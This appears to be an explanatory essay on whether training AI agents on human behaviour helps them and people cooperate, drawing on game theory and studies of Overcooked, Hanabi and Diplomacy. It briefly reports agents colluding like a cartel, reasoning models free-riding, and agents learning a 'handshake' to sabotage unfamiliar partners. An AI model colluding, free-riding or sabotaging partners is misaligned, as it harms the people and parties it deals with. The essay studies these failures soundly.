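# Does training AI on human behaviour help AI agents, and people, cooperate with each other?

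## Cooperation, human data and the three kinds of pairing

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "cooperation" to mean that two or more parties find a way to improve their joint welfare. Drivers cooperate when they merge without colliding, and software agents cooperate when they agree on a delivery date for their owners. An AI system can learn how to behave in these situations by practising with other AI systems, most often copies of itself. It can also learn from human data, meaning any record of human behaviour that developers use in training.

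The early argument for training on human data concerned AI that works alongside people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that agents trained only with other AI agents will misjudge a human partner, and that this does harm when the two share a task. A machine playing chess benefits when its opponent blunders, but if it is cooking with a person, a blunder it did not expect spoils the dish for both. In *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of its curriculum, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks students why human data might also help when AI systems deal with each other, or when people do.

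### Who deals with whom

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish cooperation among people, among machines, and between people and machines, and they expect each to work differently. Machines may exchange far more information than people can, follow the principles of rational choice more closely, and develop signals that people find hard to interpret. They may also work only with partners whose behaviour falls in a narrow range. An AI system with a human partner has to cope with human habits and expectations. For example, self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at intersections to assert themselves. When the aim is cooperation among people, the AI is an adviser, a go-between or another member of the group, and its presence can change how the people treat each other.

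A good result in one pairing therefore does not imply a good result in another, as Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. They ran the same game with all three pairings. One player describes an ambiguous figure made of simple shapes, the partner has to pick it out of a grid, and the two swap roles each turn. Each of ten figures comes up five times over 50 turns, so a pair can settle on names for them. Pairs of students went from 81% correct in the first ten turns to 93% in the last ten, while their descriptions shrank from about 20 words to 6. Pairs of two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 56% to 99%, but were still using about 56 words a turn at the end. Mixed pairs went from 54% to only about 70%.

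The students and GPT-5 each did well with partners of their own kind, so neither lacked the skill. The students mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied on geometry. When Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to write short descriptions built on comparisons, its messages became as brief as those of human pairs and accuracy rose a little, but the mixed pairs still did clearly worse than the human pairs. The study covered only one game and one model. Because the AI pairs were copies of the same system, the 99% result may not carry over to pairs of AI systems from different developers.

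*CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work together, proposes that cooperation between humans and AI draws on the same underlying abilities as cooperation between AI agents. That may well be true of the ability to state one's intentions or to understand a partner's goals. Every pairing would then need these abilities, though the mixed pairs in the figure game suggest that they are not enough. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) finds that AI neither consistently weakens nor consistently strengthens cooperation among people, and attributes the outcome to the norms, incentives and expectations around the AI.

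### Matching and temptation

People use "cooperation" for two different problems. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) illustrates them with a shared road. Drivers have to settle which side to use, and each driver then has to keep to that side even when crossing over to overtake would save time.

Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor. Each keeps to its own left or its own right, and they pass if both keep left or both keep right. This is a coordination game, an interaction in which the parties want the same outcome but must match their choices to reach it. In the table, the first number in each cell is agent A's score and the second is agent B's.

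| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of behaviours, one for each party, from which no party gains by changing its own alone. In the corridor game, "both left" and "both right" are equilibria. Both tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, though less obviously: against a partner who tosses a coin, left and right each score one half on average, so neither party gains by switching. The payoffs give no reason to prefer left to right. In practice, the parties settle on one by convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate that each party keeps because the others keep it. Driving on a given side began as a convention, as Dafoe and colleagues note, before governments made it law.

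In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A earns half a point more by defecting, whatever B does (1.5 instead of 1 if B cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if B defects), and the same holds for B. In a single round, the only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each player 0, although both would get 1 if they cooperated.

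Groups face the same dilemma. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, describe the public-goods game, in which players keep a sum or pay it into a pool that grows by some factor and is then shared equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. With four players, one unit each and a pool that doubles, each player ends up with 2 if all contribute. If one holds back, the pool is 6 and each share is 1.5, so the player who held back has 2.5, including the unit they kept. Repeating the game can change the incentives, because a player who defects in one round may lose the others' cooperation in later rounds. That threat works only if the others practise conditional cooperation, which means they cooperate as long as others do and withdraw when others stop.

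How much human data could help depends on the game. From a record of which side people take in corridors, an agent can learn all it needs to pass a person who shares the habit. From a record of people contributing to a common pool, it can learn what contributors do, but it can still earn more by holding back, and further training on its own score may teach it to. Many real cases combine features of both games. In the game called Bach or Stravinsky, which the Cooperative AI Foundation uses as an example, two friends would rather go to the same concert than split up, but they disagree about which one. If they go together, one earns 2 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky, and the other earns the reverse.

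### Copies and strangers

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it can observe. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) write it as π(a | τ), the probability that the agent takes action a given τ, everything it has seen and done so far. In self-play, developers train an agent with copies of itself. The self-play score is the score a policy gets when paired with its own copy. In cross-play, developers test separately trained agents together.

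The corridor shows how far apart the two scores can lie. An agent in self-play starts with no preference. By accident its copies match on one side a little more often, the reward strengthens that choice, and training ends with a firm habit. Say the habit is "left" with probability p and "right" with probability 1 − p. Whichever it is, the agent matches its own copy every time and scores 1. Now take two agents from separate training runs. They match if both learned left, which has probability p², or if both learned right, which has probability (1 − p)². Their expected score is

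p² + (1 − p)²

which comes to one half when each side is equally likely. Nothing in the self-play score gives warning of this.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure with robots that swerve to avoid each other and crash half the time when they come from different training runs. The paper connects this to equilibrium selection, the old game-theory problem of how parties should choose among several equilibria when nothing in the game singles one out. More options make the problem worse. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) had two agents each pick one of ten levers. The agents scored 1 if they matched on any of nine levers and 0.9 if they matched on the tenth. Self-play agents scored the full 1 with their training partners but failed with self-play agents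 from other runs. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match about 11% of the time. The tenth lever would have been the safe choice between strangers, but an agent that maximises its score with its own copy has no reason to choose it.

By the same formula, if separate training runs tend to favour the same side, so that p is 0.9 rather than 0.5, the expected score rises to 0.82. A shared record of human behaviour could have this effect. Two agents that each adopt the majority side in the same record always match, but two that learn from populations with opposite habits never do. Other researchers look for ways to coordinate without such data. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) lists the absence of behavioural data among the usual assumptions of zero-shot coordination, the study of how agents can work with partners they have never met.

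The gap is large in games more complicated than the corridor. For one version of the cooperative card game Yokai, Chirra and colleagues give published scores for a standard learning method of 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 between separate runs. The gap can be much smaller. Coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and test programs, produced policies for the same game, and those made with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with their own copies and 7.3 across runs. However, another run of the same method is about the least unfamiliar new partner an agent can meet, and Chirra and colleagues treat success across runs as necessary but not sufficient for working with unfamiliar partners.

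### What human data records

Text is by far the most plentiful kind of human data. It includes advice, stories, contracts, quarrels and apologies. Except in sources such as forum threads and transcripts, it more often describes people's dealings with each other than records them directly. It is also no longer all written by people. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with very few before 2022. Because this estimate counts pages rather than words, and developers filter what they collect, the share in any particular training set may be quite different.

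A single-person demonstration records someone competently carrying out a task, such as steering a robot arm or writing a model answer to a question. Usually no partner responds, so the recording contains little information about how people adjust to one another.

Logs of people playing together do capture that adjustment. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints from the others. All the games come from one website, whose players share a set of strategies called the H-group conventions. The logs, though large, record one community's habits, and people who had never agreed on what a hint means would play differently.

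Logs of people dealing with AI resemble logs of people dealing with each other, but they record different behaviour, because people adapt to their partner. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people played Overcooked, a game of cooking and serving soup together, with an AI partner. They seemed more inclined to deliver the finished dishes than to load the pot, with no visible change in the team's results. In the figure game, the students wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other students, although nobody had told them what their partner was. An agent trained on such logs would learn how people adapt to a machine, which may be a poor guide to how they treat each other.

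Written conventions are the most compact kind of human data. They define what a hint should mean, whereas a game log only contains examples, and a stranger could hardly guess the meaning otherwise. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that taught themselves to hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Written conventions don't show how people bend them, though. Dizdarević and colleagues note that players often mix and adapt the H-group strategies within a single game.

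### Three ways to use it

Developers can use human data to set an agent's first policy. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict people's recorded actions from what those people could observe. The agent then acts on the predictions. Language models begin similarly. Training on a very large amount of text, mostly written by people, produces a base model, which only predicts how a text continues. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it includes further training on chosen examples, rewards for answers that people prefer, and rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Post-training can add records of human behaviour, such as written demonstrations, and of human judgement, such as preferences. It can also move a model away from human data, because rewards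 for correct arithmetic record neither behaviour nor judgement, and developers increasingly replace human examples with synthetic ones.

Human data can also constrain later training. A cloned policy performs badly in situations that the human data does not cover, so developers often train it further by reward. They can keep it from drifting into private conventions by penalising it for departing from the original cloned policy, which serves as its anchor policy.

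The third use of human data is to build simulated partners. For each kitchen layout in Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues cloned players from about 16 recorded human games, then trained a separate agent to play well with a clone. Dizdarević and colleagues combined all three uses in one project. They cloned a Hanabi policy from their logs, improved it through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, and now offer the resulting agents as stand-ins for people so that other researchers can test their own systems with them.

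Using human data to set an agent's first policy or to limit its later training counts as starting from human behaviour, because it shapes what the agent itself does. With a simulated partner, the human data shapes the partner's behaviour instead. An agent trained with this partner may end up acting in ways no person would, as long as they suit the partner. Two agents that have each learned to let a person go first through a doorway could work smoothly with people but get stuck when they meet each other there.

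## The case for starting from human behaviour, premise by premise

For human data to improve cooperation in all three pairings, six things have to be true:

1. Many interactions have several equilibria, and AI agents trained only among themselves may settle on an arbitrary one or a bad one.
2. Human behaviour records solutions that work.
3. A learning system can extract these solutions from data.
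4. The solutions survive further training.
5. They carry over to AI partners.
6. AI systems that have them improve how people treat each other.

No pairing needs the whole list.

| Premise | Person and AI | AI and AI | Person and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Several equilibria | needed | needed | needed |
| 2. Human solutions work | needed | needed | needed |
| 3. Data reveals them | needed | needed | needed |
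| 4. They survive training | needed | needed | needed |
| 5. They carry over to AI partners | | needed | |
| 6. They improve how people treat each other | | | needed |

### Why the starting point matters

Suppose two agents can carry a heavy crate together for 2 points each, or each carry a small box alone for 1.5. An agent that goes to the crate alone scores 0. Both going to the crate and both carrying boxes are equilibria, and both agents prefer the crate. If the partner goes to the crate with probability q, going there earns 2q points on average, which is more than the box earns only when q is above 0.75. Agents that start at random find their partner at the crate half the time, so going there earns 1 point on average, and training by reward pushes both agents towards the boxes. But if they start by copying a population in which 90% of people go to the crate, going there earns 1.8 points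 on average, and the same training reinforces that choice.

*The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2020), a review of the evidence on why people cooperate, describes human societies in similar terms. Each stable pattern of behaviour has a "basin of attraction", the range of starting points from which a population settles into it. Full cooperation and full defection can both be stable under identical conditions. In the crate example, human data helps by placing the agents in the right basin.

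None of this matters much in two-player games of pure competition such as chess, where an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022), a paper on the board game Diplomacy, points out that this guarantee disappears once a game involves cooperation. Self-play may then produce a poor partner for people, even with unlimited computing power.

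In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe and often need each other's support. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes an agent, DORA, that learned without any human data and became superhuman at a two-player version. With all seven players, it reached an equilibrium very different from human play. A single agent built on human data lost badly when the other six players were DORA agents, and a single DORA agent did no better than average when the other six were built on human data.

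The Diplomacy result is evidence that self-play can settle on a different equilibrium from the one people use, but not that this equilibrium is bad. The difference alone can cause problems for an AI that has to work with people. Among AI agents, premise 1 matters when separately trained agents meet, as in the corridor example, or when they have all settled on an equilibrium like the one in the boxes example.

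Human data does not rule out a bad equilibrium either. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that AI models follow the majority in a group, which helps very large groups coordinate. But models that did very well on a simple visual test when tested alone gave wrong answers under pressure from the majority, and groups could also adopt unsafe values. Psychologists found a similar effect in people seventy years ago.

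### Do human norms solve anything?

Some norms clearly help people cooperate. In an example from Henrich and Muthukrishna, five fishers live in a band with their families, and each has a 5% chance of a catch on any day. A family that eats only its own fish has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of going a 30-day month without any. If all five share, the band goes without only if nobody catches anything all month, and the chance of that is less than 0.05% (0.95¹⁵⁰). But a fisher who makes a catch might prefer to keep it. Sharing norms last because the group penalises people who break them, for instance by damaging their reputation or withdrawing help.

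Researchers built models of reputation and punishment to explain large-scale cooperation, and found that these mechanisms can sustain any behaviour that requires as much sacrifice as cooperating does, whether or not anyone benefits. Henrich and Muthukrishna's examples include food taboos, clothing customs, foot-binding and female genital cutting. In their account, most of the norms that could be stable are neutral or harmful, so cooperation would be rare if nothing selected the cooperative ones.

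Henrich and Muthukrishna describe three processes that could select among social norms. Powerful people may push for norms that suit themselves. Floods, epidemics and other shocks favour whichever norms are hardest to dislodge. Competition between groups favours norms that benefit the group, and it can happen without violence when people copy successful communities or move to them. Only this last process tends to favour cooperation as such, and it favours cooperation within the group. The Turkana of Kenya, for example, consider it wrong to raid other Turkana but not to raid neighbouring peoples. Henrich and Muthukrishna also describe corruption and nepotism as small-scale cooperation, among relatives and friends, that undermines cooperation on a larger scale.

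Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, is less convinced by the role of group competition. He accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that people punish norm-breakers indiscriminately or adopt their group's norms without question, as existing models assume. He argues that individuals and groups assess norms and reshape them to serve their own interests. If so, norms may be better designed than blind selection would make them, but designed to benefit the people who had the most influence over them.

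Premise 2 therefore holds only in a limited form. Human behaviour contains many solutions that work, but also customs that benefit some people at others' expense. A learner can't tell which kind a custom is from the fact that it has lasted.

### Levine and Muthukrishna's answer

AI agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still produce outcomes that nobody wanted, or make deals that hurt outsiders. Sydney Levine, a psychologist who studies moral judgement, and Michael Muthukrishna, co-author of the review, take up this problem in a research project. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) gives their reasons for using human cooperation as a guide. Over time, people have tested many arrangements for keeping each other cooperative, and researchers can learn from those that failed as well as those that worked. Philosophers have worked out standards for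 what makes an agreement fair or a rule legitimate. And agents that reason about norms as people do may be easier for people to predict and trust.

Not all of these reasons support training on human data. A designer could study the track record and build a reputation system for agents never trained on human games. The philosophical standards are what people have argued for, which may differ considerably from what they do. Predictability is the most direct reason to make agents behave like people, but it applies mainly when people are involved. Two AI agents trading with each other gain little from being easy for a person to predict, unless someone has to supervise them.

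The project description includes the objection that the sanctions that sustain cooperation also enforce other customs, some of them harmful. Levine and Muthukrishna reply that they plan to judge the norms agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness, rather than treat a norm's survival as proof of its worth.

One such standard comes from contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what the people affected could agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, interpret this as mutual benefit: each party should expect to do better under the agreement than under its best alternative. For an arrangement x that affects N parties, they measure the benefit by multiplying everyone's gains:

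Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is what party i gains compared with not cooperating. If two parties gain 2 each, the product is 4. If one gains 5 and the other 0.5, the total gain is larger, but the product is only 2.5. An arrangement that leaves any party worse off is not mutually beneficial, which rules out foot-binding when the girls are counted as parties.

The result depends on which people and agents are counted. If two selling agents agree to raise prices, both gain but the buyers lose, so the deal looks fine only when the buyers are left out. The Centre for Human Progress describes this risk, noting that agents that can bargain can also collude, like a cartel.

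Working out an ideal agreement every time would take too long, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI choose among substitutes that take less effort. It could simulate the negotiation, consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or apply a stored rule. The best choice is the one with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the effort it takes. They compare training on human examples and preferences to following precedent, one of the methods that takes the least effort, where the system gives the judgement that best matches earlier cases.

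It is sensible to follow human practice by default and let an explicit standard overrule it when the stakes justify the effort. But this assumes that the stored rules came from something like a fair bargain, which is doubtful where powerful people set the norms. It also needs a reliable judge, and the Centre for Human Progress cites work by Tennant and colleagues in which frontier AI models changed a moral judgement in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. The project has yet to test which human mechanisms help groups of agents cooperate, so for now its argument is a reason to run experiments.

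### Getting the solution out of the data, and keeping it

Records of behaviour often leave out what sustains it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer; if it is rejected, both get nothing. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that over 70% of non-student American adults rejected an offer of 10%, while 85% of Fijian villagers accepted one. Yet the Fijians made fairly generous offers.

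In the village, by contrast, a family that repeatedly breaks the norms loses its good standing, and its neighbours then do nothing if somebody harms it. After one family worked on Sundays, thieves took its cooking pots and crops, and someone set fire to one of its fields. An agent trained only on the Fijian game records would see generous offers and little punishment. It might learn to be generous, or it might learn that low offers are safe, but in either case it would not learn how the village sanctions people who break its norms.

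A learner can also extract a rule correctly and get a bad result from it. Conditional cooperation is a real human habit, but its results depend on how the others begin. In another experiment, children took turns choosing either two rewards for each child or three for themselves and none for their partner. Children in both Los Angeles and Fiji learned to respond in kind, but older children in Fiji increasingly chose the selfish option, so responding in kind reduced cooperation.

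Further training can then weaken the habit, especially in social dilemmas. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) found signs of this in DipNet, an agent that learned from human games to support other players' units. This behaviour seemed to deteriorate during self-play, after which 9.1% of the agent's support orders went to another player's units, compared with 14.7% in human games. Language models face a similar risk. Liu and colleagues found that post-training usually made cooperation fall more sharply when agents could see a long history of past rounds.

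### Could an AI simply adapt?

Starting from human behaviour would matter less if an AI could learn about each partner on the spot. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Overcooked paper by Carroll and colleagues, discussed this with a commenter under his 2019 post about the paper. The commenter asked whether a very good strategy might be to learn nothing about humans in advance and just adapt to whatever player turns up. They argued that a powerful enough learner that favours simple explanations makes only a few more mistakes than it would if it used the best explanation it could have considered.

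A simple case shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose the partner follows one of N fixed rules, and the learner always predicts what most of the remaining rules predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or nine for a thousand rules and nineteen for a million.

Shah answered that the larger the set of agents you have to be ready for, the less you can coordinate with them. For example, you can probably match a human's choice when you both have to say "Heads" or "Tails", but you have no hope of doing so with an arbitrary agent. He also doubted that the number of mistakes would be small, or that real AI systems would be powerful enough to learn this way. Finally, he objected that an AI that updates on what people do is learning about people.

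The commenter then narrowed the proposal to an AI that does not learn about humans *during training*, and explained what it would lack. Training on human data forces a model to capture human behaviour in many contexts, in a form that programmers can use later. An AI that only adapts is not forced to do this, and may not even distinguish people from the phones and cars around them. So the commenter who had suggested doing without human data also argued that it gives an AI a broad model of people. Shah came to largely agree with the original suggestion. He thought AI systems would eventually just interact well with their environment, though he expected them to have a good concept of "human" by then.

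How much the disagreement matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. People may tolerate nine misunderstandings over a long project but not even one at a busy junction. The calculation above also assumes that the partner's rule stays fixed. Two agents that both adapt can get in each other's way. If they meet in the corridor on mismatched sides and each copies the other's last move, they swap sides forever. If each tossed a coin to choose a side, they would pass after two more tries on average, but a shared habit would have avoided the problem.

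A later paper, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), tries to prepare an agent for many partners without copying people. It generates a varied set of conventions and trains one agent to work with all of them. To keep the set varied, it rewards players for doing well with their own copies and badly with players that follow the other conventions. Players can exploit this by learning a "handshake" that identifies a copy, then sabotaging everyone else. To prevent this, the method starts a game with a mixture of partners' moves and switches without warning to ordinary self-play, so a handshake no longer reveals whether sabotage will be rewarded. Shah's point still applies. A varied set of partners helps an agent work with people only if it includes something close to what people do.

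### From people to AI partners, and back to people

For coordination games, premise 5 may require only that both AI agents learned the same human convention. Social dilemmas are harder, because human cooperation there depends on conditions that AI agents may not share. According to the Centre for Human Progress, cooperation is easier to sustain when others can see a defection and it has consequences, and somebody has to bear the burden of punishing defectors. With AI agents, the designers decide who bears it. The Fijian family also couldn't escape its reputation, because villagers are tied to their land. An agent that can return under a new name has much less to lose by defecting, even if it learned the norms faithfully.

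For AI to help people cooperate with each other, they have to pick up its good behaviour. This is plausible, because people learn norms from examples. In research that Henrich and Muthukrishna review, children in Boston were more willing to return a favour after hearing stories about characters who did so. In eight societies from Tanzania to Berlin, children shifted towards whichever choice an adult from their community endorsed on video, even when it was the selfish one, so bad norms can spread this way too. People also prefer to learn from those who seem successful, prestigious or similar to themselves, and AI may or may not seem that way to them.

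### Useful, necessary or sufficient

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks students why human data might help "at least initially". This is the weak claim, that human data is a useful place to start, whatever training follows. One version of the strong claim is that AI cannot learn to cooperate well without human data, and the other is that human data is enough by itself.

The best argument that training on human behaviour is necessary for cooperation concerns language. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* points out that agents trained from scratch with a free channel of communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English. An agent that has to talk with people must therefore learn English some other way. Two AI agents need only a shared code to understand each other, which they could acquire by training together. They may also have means of cooperating that people lack. The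 argument that AI agents need human behaviour to cooperate with each other would therefore have to rest on cases where the agents are strangers with no other common background.

The claim that training on human behaviour is sufficient for cooperation is harder to defend. Language models have learned from more human data than any other AI systems, yet they still free-ride. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two findings from 2025. Li and Shirado observed that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public-goods games.

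These examples don't refute the weak claim, but it can still fail. If carrying the crate together paid 4 each and only 10% of people in the records went to it, agents that start at random would average 2 from the crate and 1.5 from a box, so they would learn to carry the crate. Agents that start from the human records would average 0.4 from the crate, so they would stay with the boxes. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* presents freedom from human habits as an advantage for this kind of search, because DORA can explore equilibria that people have never tried. A fair test of the weak claim therefore has to compare agents with and without human data after the same later training, with each paired with the partners it is meant for.

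## Learning to work with people, with and without human data

Researchers have come closest to such a test in the cooking game Overcooked. Since 2019, several teams have trained agents with and without human data, then had people play alongside them. The results bear mainly on premise 1, because two cooks can share a kitchen in many workable ways.

### Why an unfamiliar opponent is safer than an unfamiliar partner

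Self-play has produced agents that beat human experts at Go without ever meeting a person in training. The definition of an equilibrium explains why this is possible. Let V(π, μ) be the average score an agent gets with policy π when the other player follows policy μ, and let π* and μ* be an equilibrium. The other player cannot gain by switching from μ* to anything else. In a two-player game of pure competition, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a switch cannot hurt the agent:

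V(π*, μ) ≥ V(π*, μ*) for every μ

When the two players share a single score, the other player still cannot gain by switching, but its score is now the agent's score too:

V(π*, μ) ≤ V(π*, μ*) for every μ

An agent that plays its equilibrium strategy therefore gets at least the equilibrium score against an opponent, but at most that score with a partner. How far the score falls when a partner does something unexpected depends on the game, and in the corridor the agent loses all of it.

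Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which an AI moves first and a person replies. In the competitive game, the AI expects the person to choose the reply that is worst for the AI, so it chooses the branch where that reply still leaves it 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI chooses the branch that leads to 8 points for both. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

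In two-player competition, it also matters less if separate training runs find different equilibria, because a policy from one run and an opposing policy from the other still form an equilibrium with the same score. In the corridor, however, "left" from one run and "right" from another do not form an equilibrium. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that competition also keeps self-play producing new situations, because a competitor earns reward by exploiting its copy's weaknesses. Once two cooperating copies have found an arrangement that works, neither gains by trying another, so new situations stop appearing.

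The guarantee covers an exact equilibrium policy, which training only approximates in a large game, and the guaranteed minimum may be well below the best possible result. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random breaks even on average against anyone, even a person who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper.

### Training with a cloned partner

In the version of Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues built, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. The kitchen's layout makes this difficult. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central block and collide unless they go in the same direction. In Counter Circuit, a cook can save time by passing onions across a counter, but only if the other cook picks them up.

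Carroll and colleagues split the recorded human games for each of five kitchens into two sets and trained a policy to imitate the players in each set. One of these clones served as a training partner, and the other, the proxy, stood in for people at test time. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent that played at first with a copy of itself and then increasingly with the training partner. For comparison, they trained other agents through self-play or in a small population of AI agents that learned together.

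The agents trained without human data did very well with agents like themselves but much worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even a cloned policy that had not been trained with reward. The agent trained with the clone scored much higher with the proxy, but still lower than an agent trained with the proxy itself, whose score is a rough estimate of the best possible result.

Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the awkward agents, which the proxy could not do. In a cramped kitchen, self-play agents kept trying to take one path to the serving counter even when a person was standing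 in it, and people learned to get out of the way. The clones were also poor models of people in two of the kitchens.

Carroll and colleagues observed behaviour during play that fits premise 1. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one, and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

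Carroll and colleagues built these agents to work with people, not with other AI agents. The agents learned from human data only through their training partner, though other researchers have since trained agents directly on recorded human games of Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues' experiment supports using human data to train agents that work with people, but it leaves open how two clone-trained agents would cooperate with each other.

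It also leaves open why the clone helped. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one takes an agent into more situations. Perhaps the agent benefited from this variety rather than from the clone's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because agents trained in a population, which should also have provided some variety, failed in much the same way as self-play agents. But they did not rule it out. They had trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and they wanted to try training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. They suggested that such an agent might need more general ways to coordinate, and that self-play might then arrive at the ones people use.

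### Ninety-six partners and no human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained only on the task itself and varied the partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. They first trained 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random numbers that set each agent's starting point. Since separate runs can settle on different conventions, the group covers more of them than any single agent. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill from 32 training runs.

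In the second stage, they froze these partners and trained a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game. Frozen partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. Agents in a population that learns together tend to converge on the same way of playing, so they end up with little more variety than in self-play.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different kinds of agents. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had learned together, or an agent trained with a human clone (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although this preference was barely significant against the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). The clone-trained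 agent did better than the self-play agent, as in 2019.

The early versions were essential. When Strouse and colleagues trained with only the 32 finished agents, deliveries with a proxy for human players fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. With untrained partners, they fell from 8.6 to 1.0. The 32 finished agents still had different conventions, so the new agent still encountered that variety but no longer practised with partners who play badly. This gives some support to an explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that their clone may have helped partly because it was clumsy rather than because it had specifically human habits.

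However, the comparison with human data was not quite even. The clone-trained agent trained with one kind of partner and its rival trained with 96, so the effect of human data is hard to separate from the effect of variety. Strouse and colleagues report that their clones learned from 12,000 steps of play per kitchen, compared with 18,000 for those of Carroll and colleagues. Their clone-trained agent also strongly favoured one of two pots, whereas the 2019 agent used both, so theirs may have been a weaker version of the method.

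Strouse and colleagues trained their agents without human data, but used it to make some of the decisions about how to train them. They tested populations of 4 to 128 agents with the human proxy before settling on 32. Average deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 agents to 10.6 with 32, and then levelled off.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent also did well with AI partners, delivering 11.2 soups per game with self-play agents from training runs it had never encountered. The clone-trained agent delivered fewer with the same partners. Training with a varied population may therefore prepare an agent to work with both people and unfamiliar AI agents better than training with a single human clone.

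### A model that generates partners

Any population of training partners is finite, and the number of strategies people might use grows quickly as a task becomes more complex. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the population with a model that can generate new partners. Their method, GAMMA, learns from recorded games played by either people or simulated agents.

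The model has two parts. An encoder reads a player's game τ and condenses it into 16 numbers, z, which represent the player's style. A decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training adjusts both parts to maximise

E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, game so far) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term is higher when the decoder gives more probability to the actions aₜ that the player took. In the second, q is the distribution of likely styles that the encoder outputs for a game, and KL measures how far q is from N(0, I), a standard bell curve in 16 dimensions. The weight β sets how much this distance counts. Because training keeps the styles near the bell curve, a z drawn from it at random should produce a sensible partner, perhaps one whose style lies between those of two recorded players. The agent then learns from reward, playing each game with a newly drawn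 partner.

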